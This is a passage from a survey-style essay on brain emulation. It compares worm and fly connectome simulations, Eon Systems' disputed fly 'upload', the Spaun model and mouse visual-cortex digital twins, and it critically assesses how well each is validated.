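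They then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release peptides and certain other signals outside synapses. These worms had fewer functional connections, and their responses agreed better with the map. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few, weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not react. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely outside synapses, often within seconds. Before this, biologists had mostly thought of peptides as slow modulators.

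Agreement was still poor in the mutants, so signals outside synapses explain only part of the mismatch. Some of the rest may come from the simulation, whose assumptions about timing and cell properties could be wrong. But many directly wired pairs failed to respond, which the team could see without a simulation. The measured responses also predicted which neurons tend to be active together in undisturbed worms better than either the map or the simulation did. This is good evidence that the atlas contains real information about the worm that the map lacks.

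The worms in the experiment were not quite normal. Even when free to move, this strain crawls at about 0.02 mm per second after receiving the drug, compared with 0.15 mm per second for ordinary worms. The team also stimulated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas does not show what happens when two signals arrive together.

The responses also varied. Stimulating one neuron sometimes produced a response in another and sometimes did not, and even the sign of the response could change. Randi and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from the worm's internal state and recent history, along with differences between animals. Some of it could also be chance. Nolte's team could separate such causes in simulated cortex by restarting the simulation from a saved state, which nobody can do with a living worm. If an emulation left out the worm's internal state, the changes that state causes would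 look like noise.

### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues want to extend this kind of experiment to the entire nervous system. For every neuron and muscle cell, they would work out an input-output function, a rule that gives the cell's output for any combination of inputs and internal state. They compare the task to simulating a microprocessor, which engineers can do because they know how each transistor responds. Experimenters would stimulate a cell's inputs singly and in combination while recording every output, and modellers would then join the functions together and connect them to a simulated body. To succeed, the model would have to reproduce the worm's behaviour, including how much it varies, under new stimuli and interventions.

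Testing neurons in combination would take a long time. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs. At the pace of Randi's experiment, one stimulation every 30 seconds, stimulating each pair once would take about 380 hours, five times as long as all of that team's recordings put together. Stimulating each of the roughly 4.5 million groups of three would take more than four years of continuous work. Researchers could skip most combinations, because each neuron receives direct input from only some of the others, but they would have to repeat the rest many times to average out the variation between trials.

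Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, reports that Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording lead the coalition behind the plan, which is nicknamed "The Worminator Project". There was no public estimate of its cost when the survey appeared in September 2025, and the survey says only that the project team expects to need thousands of hours of experiments. At that time, no focused research organisation (a non-profit set up for a single large scientific project) was dedicated to emulating the worm. The best recordings from freely moving worms covered about half of the nervous system, and no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

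Modellers have begun to use the existing data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, describes a model of the neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Its creators stimulated these neurons one at a time in the simulation and compared the responses with those in Randi and colleagues' atlas, the kind of check that a model fitted only to correlations needs.

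Even if the full plan succeeds, it will produce a population of plausible worms rather than a copy of an individual worm. The researchers would pool measurements from many animals, which is possible because every worm has the same identifiable neurons. To represent the differences between worms, they would run the model many times with parameters drawn from the measured range, and no simulated worm would need to match one that ever lived.

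Someone who wanted to copy a particular person could not pool data in this way, because human neurons have no exact counterparts in other people's brains. Measuring the person directly would also be impractical, since stimulating each of 86 billion neurons once, at one every 30 seconds, would take about 82,000 years. The survey proposes using small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to brains that nobody can record in full. The worm results suggest that the map of such a brain would need molecular labels that current connectomes lack, for peptides and their receptors as well as for synapses.

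## The fruit fly and the claim that it was uploaded

The fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, and it can navigate, court a mate and learn. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. People spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons for the first version, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

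The fly's map has much the same gaps as the worm's, but a simulation built on it still made many correct predictions. In 2026 a company connected that simulation to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of the map. That is 91% of the later count, just enough to call the model "whole-brain". They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave them all the same resting voltage (−52 mV), threshold (−45 mV) and time constant (20 ms). The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

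w = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 mV

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The team based it on the neuron's transmitter, which a machine-learning program predicted from the appearance of its synapses. They treated acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They also treated dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as excitatory, although these often act as neuromodulators.

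The 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. The team chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. All the other numbers came from the map, the transmitter predictions or earlier work on flies.

A spike reaches the next neuron after 1.8 ms and adds w to that neuron's input g. The input then fades while it pulls on the voltage v (with times in ms and voltages in mV):

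dg/dt = −g/5

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52))/20

These equations imply that one spike through one excitatory synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 mV, with the peak about 9 ms after the spike arrives. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so roughly 160 synapses would each have to deliver a spike at the same time to make the neuron fire.

The model is deterministic except for its input. The team made the sensory neurons fire at random moments around a chosen average rate and averaged the results of 30 one-second runs. The network is silent until someone stimulates it, whereas many neurons in a living brain fire all the time.

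### Predictions for feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. In the simulation, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 and other motor neurons involved in feeding. When the team stimulated the neurons on only one side, the MN9 on the opposite side responded more strongly, which fits how a real fly bends its proboscis towards the food.

To check that this depended on the wiring, the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. MN9 fired strongly in every run with the real strengths but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because the team had used it to set the free parameter, but that advantage is too small to explain the gap.

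Even with strong stimulation, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded to sugar. The team took the 200 most active and stimulated them one at a time to see which could make MN9 fire. Then they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again and silenced the same 200 one at a time to see which ones MN9 depended on. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. Real flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar, and the simulation identified three of those five.

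The team also tested predictions about neurons whose role they did not yet know. For each of 106 neuron types in the feeding region of the brain, they bred flies in which red light switches on only that type, and watched whether ten of those flies lifted the proboscis. When they stimulated the same types in the simulation at 50 spikes a second, 11 activated MN9, and 10 of those 11 also made living flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types that did not activate MN9 in the simulation, four made at least some flies lift it.

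A more surprising prediction was about taste neurons called Ir94e, which other researchers had linked to the attraction of weak salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. Bitter-sensing neurons did cancel it. When the team switched on each group in real flies, both kept the flies from extending the proboscis to weak sugar water, but only the bitter neurons stopped the response to strong sugar water. The model had correctly predicted both the inhibition and which group was weaker.

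The model also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water share more than half of their neurons. When the team silenced neurons to test its predictions about drinking, the response to water fell for five of the six types the model predicted would matter and did not change for four of the five types it predicted would not.

The team also tested the model on grooming, which uses a separate circuit. When dust disturbs a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons there make it brush them with its front legs. The team stimulated 147 of these neurons in the simulation and looked for cells that, when silenced, reduced the activity of an output neuron for grooming by more than 20%. Besides the output neuron itself, they found three cells, all from types that earlier experiments had linked to grooming.

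The most informative result involved two groups of touch neurons that both connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly excited the cell, and calcium imaging in living flies showed the same, although the direct connections on the map would lead a reader to expect both groups to excite it. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, which may explain the difference, but nobody had tested that explanation in a fly when the paper appeared.

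### What the accuracy figure counts

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could check agreed with experiments. The predictions are coarse, such as whether a neuron responds to a taste or whether switching it on moves the proboscis. The 91% figure does not measure how well the model reproduces spike times or firing rates, and the team says the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

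The 106 types of neuron in the light experiment account for most of the 164 predictions, and most of them do nothing to the proboscis. Guessing "no response" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 (87%), compared with 101 (95%) for the model. Without this experiment, the model's accuracy falls to 84%, or about 49 of 58 predictions.

The accuracy percentage partly understates the model's success, because finding the few active types is harder than dismissing the rest. Of 11 types picked at random from the 106, one or two on average would move the proboscis. The chance that at least ten would is about one in three billion. That effectively rules out luck, but a cruder method of following strong connections through the map might also have done well.

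The model's errors have recognisable causes. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't do so in the model. Phantom probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, and the model's neurons don't fire at rest, so there is nothing to silence. The model was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea. When the team disabled, in Usnea alone, a gene that neurons need to make peptides, the flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea may therefore send peptide signals that bypass the wiring, as some signals do in the worm.

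The model remained accurate when the team changed its free parameter by 30%, scoring 85% with the lower value and 88% with the higher one. Its results depended more on whether each transmitter was treated as excitatory or inhibitory. Glutamate can be either in flies. When the team treated it as excitatory, the bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

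This result is hard to compare with the worm's, although it looks much better at first. The simulation from the worm's map predicted the size of responses less accurately than a simple average. But the worm researchers measured how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons affected each other, while the fly researchers mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits with short paths from sensation to movement. They chose feeding partly because the whole circuit lies inside the mapped brain. Nobody has tested the model's other 100,000 or so neurons in the same way.

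### From virtual dust to moving legs

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, hired Philip Shiu and set out to give his model a body. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards banana slices, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and starts to eat. A picture of a brain with flickering neurons appears beside the fly.

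Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from 10 March, explains how it works. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model that other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints and runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Every 15 ms, the brain model receives the latest sensory input and computes a response. The body then moves for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses next.

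When virtual dust collects on the antennae, for example, the program activates the touch neurons there. Their spikes spread through Shiu's network and reach neurons known to trigger grooming. The program reads the activity of those neurons and sends the body a command to groom, and a separate controller then computes the leg movements. Walking works similarly. A neuron called oDN1 sets the forward speed, two types called DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the steps.

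| Link | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| World to senses | activates taste neurons for food and touch neurons for dust | neurons identified by earlier research; their firing rates set by hand |
| Vision | calculates the activity of the visual neurons | wiring based on the connectome; other values trained on a visual task |
| Brain | spreads the spikes through the network | wiring from the connectome; signs predicted by software; one fitted number |
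| Brain to commands | turns the activity of a few neurons into speed, turning, grooming or feeding | neurons identified by earlier research; the size of their effect set by hand |
| Commands to legs | moves the joints | controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | responds to forces and contact | scan of a real fly and a physics engine |

Only the two brain models, one for vision and one for the rest of the brain, use the connectome. Lappalainen and colleagues built the visual model, and Eon calls its activity in the demonstration "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The other model determines when the fly grooms, eats or turns. But Eon uses only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body.

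Eon's simulation links the brain's commands to the legs without simulating any of the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons there turn the brain's signals into coordinated steps. The company compares its approach to driving a car, where a person can predict a lot from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair if the goal is only to predict where the fly will go, but an emulation has to reproduce the mechanism behind the movement at some level of detail.

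### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on 8 March that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The announcement from Eon Systems (2026) also described future uploads of people, who would keep their memories and values and be free from illness and death. Wissner-Gross told viewers that they were not looking at an animation. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, and eventually a human one.

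The technical post appeared two days after Andregg's announcement and was far more cautious. It describes the fly as a combination of existing models and "a research platform and a demonstration platform", and does not use the word "upload" for it. It says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the virtual fly would respond to the same input much more uniformly than a real one does. It warns readers not to treat the result as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

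The description of the accuracy figure also changed as it spread. In a text that Human Progress reposted, Wissner-Gross wrote that Shiu's model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". This probably refers to the 101 correct results out of 106 in the light experiment, which concerned a single movement of the proboscis. Citing Eon, Gizmodo then reported that the virtual neurons' firing matched that of real ones with 95% accuracy, but nobody had measured how well the firing matched.

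Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that his most important advice, which he said the company ignored, was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. In a longer statement on X, he called the video misleading. He argued that neuroscientists still lack measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, that collecting them may take decades, and that a true upload would have to show realistic activity in all of the fly's neurons. Andregg replied to criticism of the body by saying that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped. Eon therefore had to improvise, and a large part of the animal was never copied.

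The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the body model could hide errors in the brain model. If the body already has routines for walking and balancing, a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain still produces a step. The virtual world also makes the task easy, because only one action may make sense at each moment. Carboncopies wanted evidence that the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

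The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point with a much simpler alternative. A short script that makes the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk would produce nearly the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their virtual fly behaving very similarly without a connectome.

Andregg told The Verge that he did not see uploading as "a binary concept" and that there were different levels of it. This is reasonable in principle, since an emulation can be more or less detailed. But the essay argues that if a simplified model based on a connectome counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's model already was one in 2024, before Eon added anything. This seems right, and it means that Eon's work was useful engineering but did not produce a new kind of copy. Shiu told The Transmitter, for its article *‘Digital sphinx’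 raises questions about connectome models*, that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

Independent researchers also had little to check. Eon had published code for the brain model from the 2024 paper, but The Decoder reported in March that the company had not released the part that connects the brain to the body. Eon does not appear to have published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly since then.

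### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a realistic walk can reveal little about the network that produces it. In *The digital sphinx*, a preprint that eLife later published with reviews, they controlled a virtual fly with the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs.

The virtual fly has 148 sensor signals for the positions and movements of its legs and body. The team connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what the neurons normally detect. Activity then spread through the 302 simulated neurons, and an artificial neural network translated the output of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs.

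The team trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score rewarded leg movements that resembled those in recordings of real flies. The worm's wiring did not change during training. The resulting animal walked realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination close to those in the recordings. The team calls the result "biologically meaningless", because a worm's neurons have nothing to do with how a fly walks.

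They suggest that the worm's connectome only supplied rich enough activity for the trained network to use, and a randomly connected network would have done as well. That is plausible but untested. They compared the virtual fly's walk with that of real flies, but did not compare the worm's wiring with any other network. One of eLife's reviewers suggested trying a random network, a shuffled version of the worm's wiring or some other simple system. Two others pointed out that a worm crawls by producing rhythmic waves, so its circuits may contain a rhythm that is also useful for walking. If so, the worm's wiring might have contributed something, though we would still learn nothing from it about a fly's brain.

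The preprint also does not show that Eon's fly works the same way. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used reinforcement learning to join its models, but Eon wrote in its post that it set the connections between brain and body by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. Brunton's team trained a flexible network directly on the output of the simulated neurons, which gave training far more room to compensate for an incorrect brain model than a few fixed commands would.

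For walking, the difference hardly matters, because in both cases the skill is outside the simulated brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. His objection is weaker for feeding, because sugar almost never activated MN9 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths. Eon could settle much of the question by running its virtual fly with shuffled wiring and publishing videos of both the shuffled and original versions.

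### Why a lifelike fly is weak evidence

One of eLife's reviewers asked how Brunton's team would have known that their model was wrong if they had put a fly's brain in it instead of a worm's. The team could not have known from watching the model walk.

Leaving steering aside, Eon's fly meets three situations: dust on its antennae, food within reach, or neither. It can respond by grooming, feeding or walking on. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign a behaviour to each situation, and only one matches the video, so a controller chosen at random would get everything right one time in 27. The video is modest evidence that the fly's controller is better than random. It is no evidence against the possibility that someone scripted the right responses, or adjusted the connection between brain and body until the fly behaved correctly.

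The light experiment was much stronger evidence, even though it involved only a twitch of the proboscis. It tested the model on 106 separate questions, and the team had not adjusted the model to fit the answers. The team also intervened inside the brain. A script can match a brain model's prediction of what a dusty fly does, but it has no Usnea neuron, so it predicts nothing about the effect of silencing one.

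More behaviours would help only if the model had to produce them without further training. A controller trained to imitate recordings of walking flies will look right when it walks, because its training rewarded that. It may fail on a slippery slope or with a missing leg, whereas a correct model of the nervous system should cope about as well as a fly does. Even a model that matched a fly in every situation anyone had tried could do so through different internal causes, as with the two worm neurons whose properties could be swapped.

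### Maps that include the nerve cord

Eon had to invent the link between brain and legs partly because the FlyWire map stops at the neck. In June 2026, Nature published a map of an adult female fly's brain and ventral nerve cord together. The researchers also worked out which muscles and organs many of the neurons connect to, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

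They then simulated how signals travel through the map to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others. Neurons that control a body part usually receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. The throat's motor neurons, for example, respond most to sensory neurons in the throat. Longer, weaker connections link these local loops, and the brain's central regions have only a weak influence on them. Rachel Wilson of Harvard University, one of the researchers, said the loops probably drive most actions directly and the central brain acts more as a supervisor.

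If she is right, Eon left out many of the circuits that do most to control a fly's movements and replaced them with trained software. The result also makes it harder to treat a brain without its body as a copy of an animal. But it is based on anatomy and a simulation, and the worm atlas showed how much measured signals can differ from both. Experimenters still have to test this by switching the loops on and off in living flies.

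In September, the Janelia Research Campus and Google released a map of an adult male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map so far. Software engineers soon had it running the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Other demonstrations showed a fly brain playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music.

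Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not connect sensation to movement through an intact connectome. Some trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, as Brunton's team had done on purpose. Others let training change the connections themselves, so the map was little more than a starting point. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it could play only the one piece of music it had learned, and it made little use of what it saw.

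Now that the nerve cord is mapped, modellers can replace some of Eon's trained controllers with simulated neurons. The wiring does not show how strongly each motor neuron pulls on its muscle or how the sensors in the legs respond to movement, so modellers will still have to find that out. This work is easier in flies than in most animals because the wiring is very similar from one fly to the next, which lets researchers combine measurements from many flies. Mineault notes that in the cortex of mammals, much more of what a circuit does comes from learning.

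## Models that perform tasks or predict recordings: Spaun and digital twins

The largest brain simulations perform no task, and Eon's fly got its ability to walk from software outside its simulated brain. Other researchers start from what a brain does rather than from its wiring. Some design networks of spiking neurons to carry out chosen tasks, and others train artificial networks to predict recordings of brain activity.

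The best-known model designed around tasks is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, published in Science in 2012. It has about 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, or one for every 34,000 in a human brain. Spaun receives a sequence of 28-by-28-pixel images and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. The first characters specify which of eight tasks to perform. It can copy a handwritten digit, recognise digits, learn by trial and error which of three options gives the most reward, recall a list, count, answer questions about a list, complete a pattern from examples, and find the rule behind a series. The same network performs all eight tasks without modification between them.

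### How a population of neurons represents a number

Spaun's designers decided what each group of neurons should represent and then calculated the connections that would make it do so. Suppose a group represents a number x between −1 and 1. Neuron i receives the current

J_i = α_i e_i x + b_i

where α_i is the neuron's gain, b_i is a constant background current, and e_i is +1 for a neuron that fires more as x rises and −1 for one that fires more as x falls. The neuron model turns this current into a firing rate a_i(x). Anyone who knows the rates can estimate x with a weighted sum:

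x̂ = Σ d_i a_i(x)

A program finds the decoding weights d_i by calculating the firing rates for many values of x and choosing the weights that minimize the average squared error.

For example, two idealised neurons can represent a quantity x if one fires 40 + 40x times a second and the other 40 − 40x times. The difference between the two rates is always 80x, so weights of 1/80 and −1/80 recover x exactly. When x is 0.5, the neurons fire 60 and 20 times a second, and (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. If noise raises the first rate to 64, the estimate becomes 0.55. Spaun uses many neurons for each quantity, so such errors partly cancel.

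The connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next group combines the sender's decoding weight with the receiver's gain and preference:

w = α_j e_j d_i

If the receiver has a gain of 2 and prefers low values, the first neuron's connection to it has a strength of 2 × (−1) × (1/80) = −0.025. With these connections, the second group represents the same x as the first. To make it represent x² instead, the designer solves for weights that make the weighted sum of the first group's responses match x². The two neurons above could not do this, because any weighted sum of their straight-line responses is another straight line. A larger group can come close if its neurons start firing at different values and have curved responses.

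The designers draw the gains and background currents at random, so two copies of Spaun built from different seeds would produce different spikes. Their groups of neurons would still represent nearly the same quantities, and the designers could decode any group during a run to see what it represented. The quantities that matter for Spaun's task are therefore much easier to predict than the spikes.

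### How the parts exchange symbols

Spaun represents a digit, or a position in a list, as a vector of 512 numbers, which Eliasmith calls a semantic pointer. To remember that 4 came first, it has to combine the vector for "4" with the vector for "first position" in a way that it can later undo. It does this with an operation called circular convolution:

(p ⊛ q)_k = Σ_j p_j q_(k−j)

where the positions wrap round at the end of the vector. With short vectors, the operation can be a simple rotation. If "first position" is (0, 1, 0) and "4" is (5, 2, 7), the result is (7, 5, 2), the digit's numbers moved one place to the right. Moving them back recovers the digit. Spaun's position vectors are random and mix all 512 numbers together, but a similar operation approximately reverses the mixing.

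To store a list, Spaun adds up the combined vectors for all its positions. When it extracts the first digit, it gets that digit's vector plus a residue from the others. On a scale where identical vectors score 1, the similarity between two random vectors of 512 numbers is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04. The residue therefore seldom resembles a wrong digit, and another group of neurons replaces the noisy vector with the closest stored one. Longer lists leave more residue and cause more mistakes. Like people, Spaun recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

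A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, controls the flow of these vectors. It compares the network's current state with a set of conditions and chooses the action whose condition fits best. An action might send a vector from the visual system to memory, or from memory to the circuits that control the arm.

### Spaun's scores and its limits

Eliasmith and colleagues found that Spaun identified 94% of handwritten digits that were not in its visual system's training data, compared with about 98% for people. When it counted silently, each step took 419 milliseconds on average, within the human range of 344 ± 135. That duration follows largely from how fast the model's neurons and synapses respond, which the team took from biology; they did not set the counting speed directly.

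The reasoning task resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Spaun sees 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5, 55, and should draw 555. It scored 88% after an adjustment for having to produce its own answers, while people choose from eight. People scored a similar 89%, but that figure covers only the five of the test's 36 puzzles that need this kind of rule.

Spaun's designers also supplied the method for finding the rule. They built a circuit that computes the change from each item to the next, averages these changes over the examples, and applies the average to the last item. The score shows that spiking neurons can carry out this method about as accurately as people solve the puzzles, though people may use a different method.

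Spaun's connections change through experience only in the task with three options. Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledged that the model could not learn completely new tasks, move its eye, or shift its attention to control what it saw. Xuan Choo's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Spaun 2.0*, addressed some of these limitations. The new version has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. It can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, adapt when an unfamiliar force pushes on its arm, and follow instructions. Following instructions lets it combine its existing operations in new ways, but does not amount to learning a new skill.

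Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) built another extension, BioSpaun, by replacing some of Spaun's point neurons with detailed multi-compartment ones. The model performed about as well as before on digit recognition, list memory and counting, so these tasks did not need the added detail. But the detail let the team simulate tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, and follow its effects from the channels to the model's behaviour.

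Spaun simulates human performance on a few tasks, by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions. People designed every operation in it, so it is unusually well understood but does only what they knew how to design.

### A model trained on mice watching films

A digital twin takes much less design than Spaun. Researchers record a brain's responses and train an artificial neural network to predict them, without having to know how the brain produces them. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's podcast episode *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a digital twin of mouse visual cortex from Andreas Tolias's laboratory at Stanford University. The laboratory's mice watched action films such as *Mad Max*.

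Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe how the model works. They call it a foundation model, a term for a large network that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It has four parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perspective | uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position |
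| Modulation | turns running and pupil size into an estimate of the animal's state |
| Core | extracts patterns from the video over space and time, and keeps a memory of recent frames |
| Readout | predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's output at one place in the image |

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas, and then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts, using between 4 and 76 minutes of that animal's responses to natural videos. For comparison, they also trained complete models on each new mouse's data alone.

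They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new stimuli. Because neurons' responses vary from trial to trial, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation by an estimate of the best possible one:

normalised score = correlation achieved / highest achievable correlation

If noise limits a perfect model to 0.5 and the actual model reaches 0.35, the normalised score is 0.7.

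| Test | Model trained on one mouse | Model with the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed for a median score above 0.65 on natural videos in every mouse | more than 60 minutes | less than 30 minutes |
| Data needed for a median score above 0.55 on drifting stripe patterns | more than an hour | 16 minutes |
| Median scores on natural videos from a separate, heavily studied mouse (33 to 53 minutes of data per session) | 0.48 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.76 |

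The stripe patterns were a hard test because no part of the network had been trained on them, and earlier models trained on natural videos had done badly with artificial images. The shared core also improved predictions for flashing dots, moving dots, noise patterns and still photographs. So the network had learned something about how mouse visual cortex responds that holds beyond the films it was trained on.

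The model still leaves a lot unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation a prediction accounts for, so a normalised score of 0.65 means the model captures about 42% of the variation that a perfect model could. It captures less than that for half of the neurons.

The normalised score also doesn't measure variation from trial to trial, which the model is not trained to reproduce. The team trained it with a penalty of the form r − y ln(r), where r is the predicted response and y the recorded one. If a neuron fires no spikes on half of the trials and two on the other half, the average penalty is r − ln(r), which is smallest when r is 1. The model therefore learns to predict one spike, a response this neuron never gives. Given the same video and behaviour, the trained network predicts the same response every time, so in this respect it is more predictable than the mouse.

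### What the twin contains

Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a digital twin can outlive the mouse, so scientists could run millions of experiments on "essentially the same animal". But the model's contents limit which experiments are possible. The neurons in Wang's model are outputs whose activity is calculated by the core. They send no signals to one another, so deleting one doesn't affect the rest. Shiu's model of the fly has much simpler equations, but it can predict how silencing a neuron would affect the proboscis.

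The twin does hold some information about anatomy. The MICrONS project used electron microscopy to map the visual cortex of the heavily studied mouse in the table. Stanford Medicine reports that the twin predicted the location and type of thousands of that mouse's neurons, as well as connections between them. These predictions work because the way a neuron responds tends to be related to where it is and which neurons it connects to. This correlation is useful to anatomists, but the twin does not use the connections it predicts to compute anything.

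Ruohan Zhang, who proposed judging brain models by how much measurement constrains them, defines "digital twin" more strictly. In an announcement from the University of Warwick, he argues that a digital twin has to represent a specific individual and stay connected to the living brain through data. A model still in use after its mouse has died does not meet the second condition. It represents the animal's visual cortex as it was during a few hours of recording, without anything the mouse learned afterwards.

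### Designing images to drive real neurons

Researchers can test such a model by using it to control a brain. They pick a neuron and start with a random image. The model calculates how the predicted response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A program changes all the pixels in the direction that raises the prediction and repeats this many times:

new image = old image + step size × (change in predicted response per change in pixel)

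If a brighter first pixel would raise the predicted response and a brighter second pixel would lower it, the program brightens the first and darkens the second. It also limits the image's overall contrast, because otherwise it could raise the prediction just by increasing the contrast. The researchers then show the finished image to the animal.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz, Cobos and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and trained a network on the recordings. They used the network to design an image to excite each chosen neuron, then showed the images to the same neurons. The designed images excited the neurons significantly more than control images did. Many contained more complex shapes than the simple striped patches that textbooks say neurons in this area prefer.

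In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published a similar experiment with macaques, *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They took a network that had learned to classify photographs and fitted weighted sums of its units to recordings from V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. The images they designed made the targeted sites respond about 40% more strongly than the best natural images they had tried. They also partly succeeded in exciting one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, even when the sites responded to overlapping regions of the picture.

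These results are stronger evidence for the model than a good score on recorded data. A program that searches millions of images for the highest predicted response will tend to find images for which the model overestimates the response. If the model had been accurate only for ordinary photographs, the designed images would probably have produced little response in the animal.

However, the researchers control the animal's neural responses by showing it images, which its own retina and visual system process. To design those images, they need to know only which images lead to which responses, so a model with entirely different internal causes could be used to design the same images. The experiments therefore support the claim that these models are good simulations of parts of the visual system, but they do not show that any of them is an emulation.

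Researchers now also use such models for experiments that would take too long in an animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes neurons that need a fixed pattern in one part of their view but tolerate changes in another. To study one part, the researchers cut 10,000 random pieces from natural photographs, combined each piece with the rest of the neuron's preferred image, and used the model to predict the neuron's responses. Showing these images to a mouse at one per second would take almost three hours per neuron. However, conclusions reached this way depend on the model correctly predicting responses to images the animal never saw.

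### How far ahead a brain can be forecast

The mouse model is given the video, so it only has to predict how neurons respond to a known input. Forecasting what a brain will do next is a different problem. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets it as a public challenge for a larval zebrafish, the only vertebrate whose brain is small and transparent enough for researchers to record nearly all of it cell by cell.

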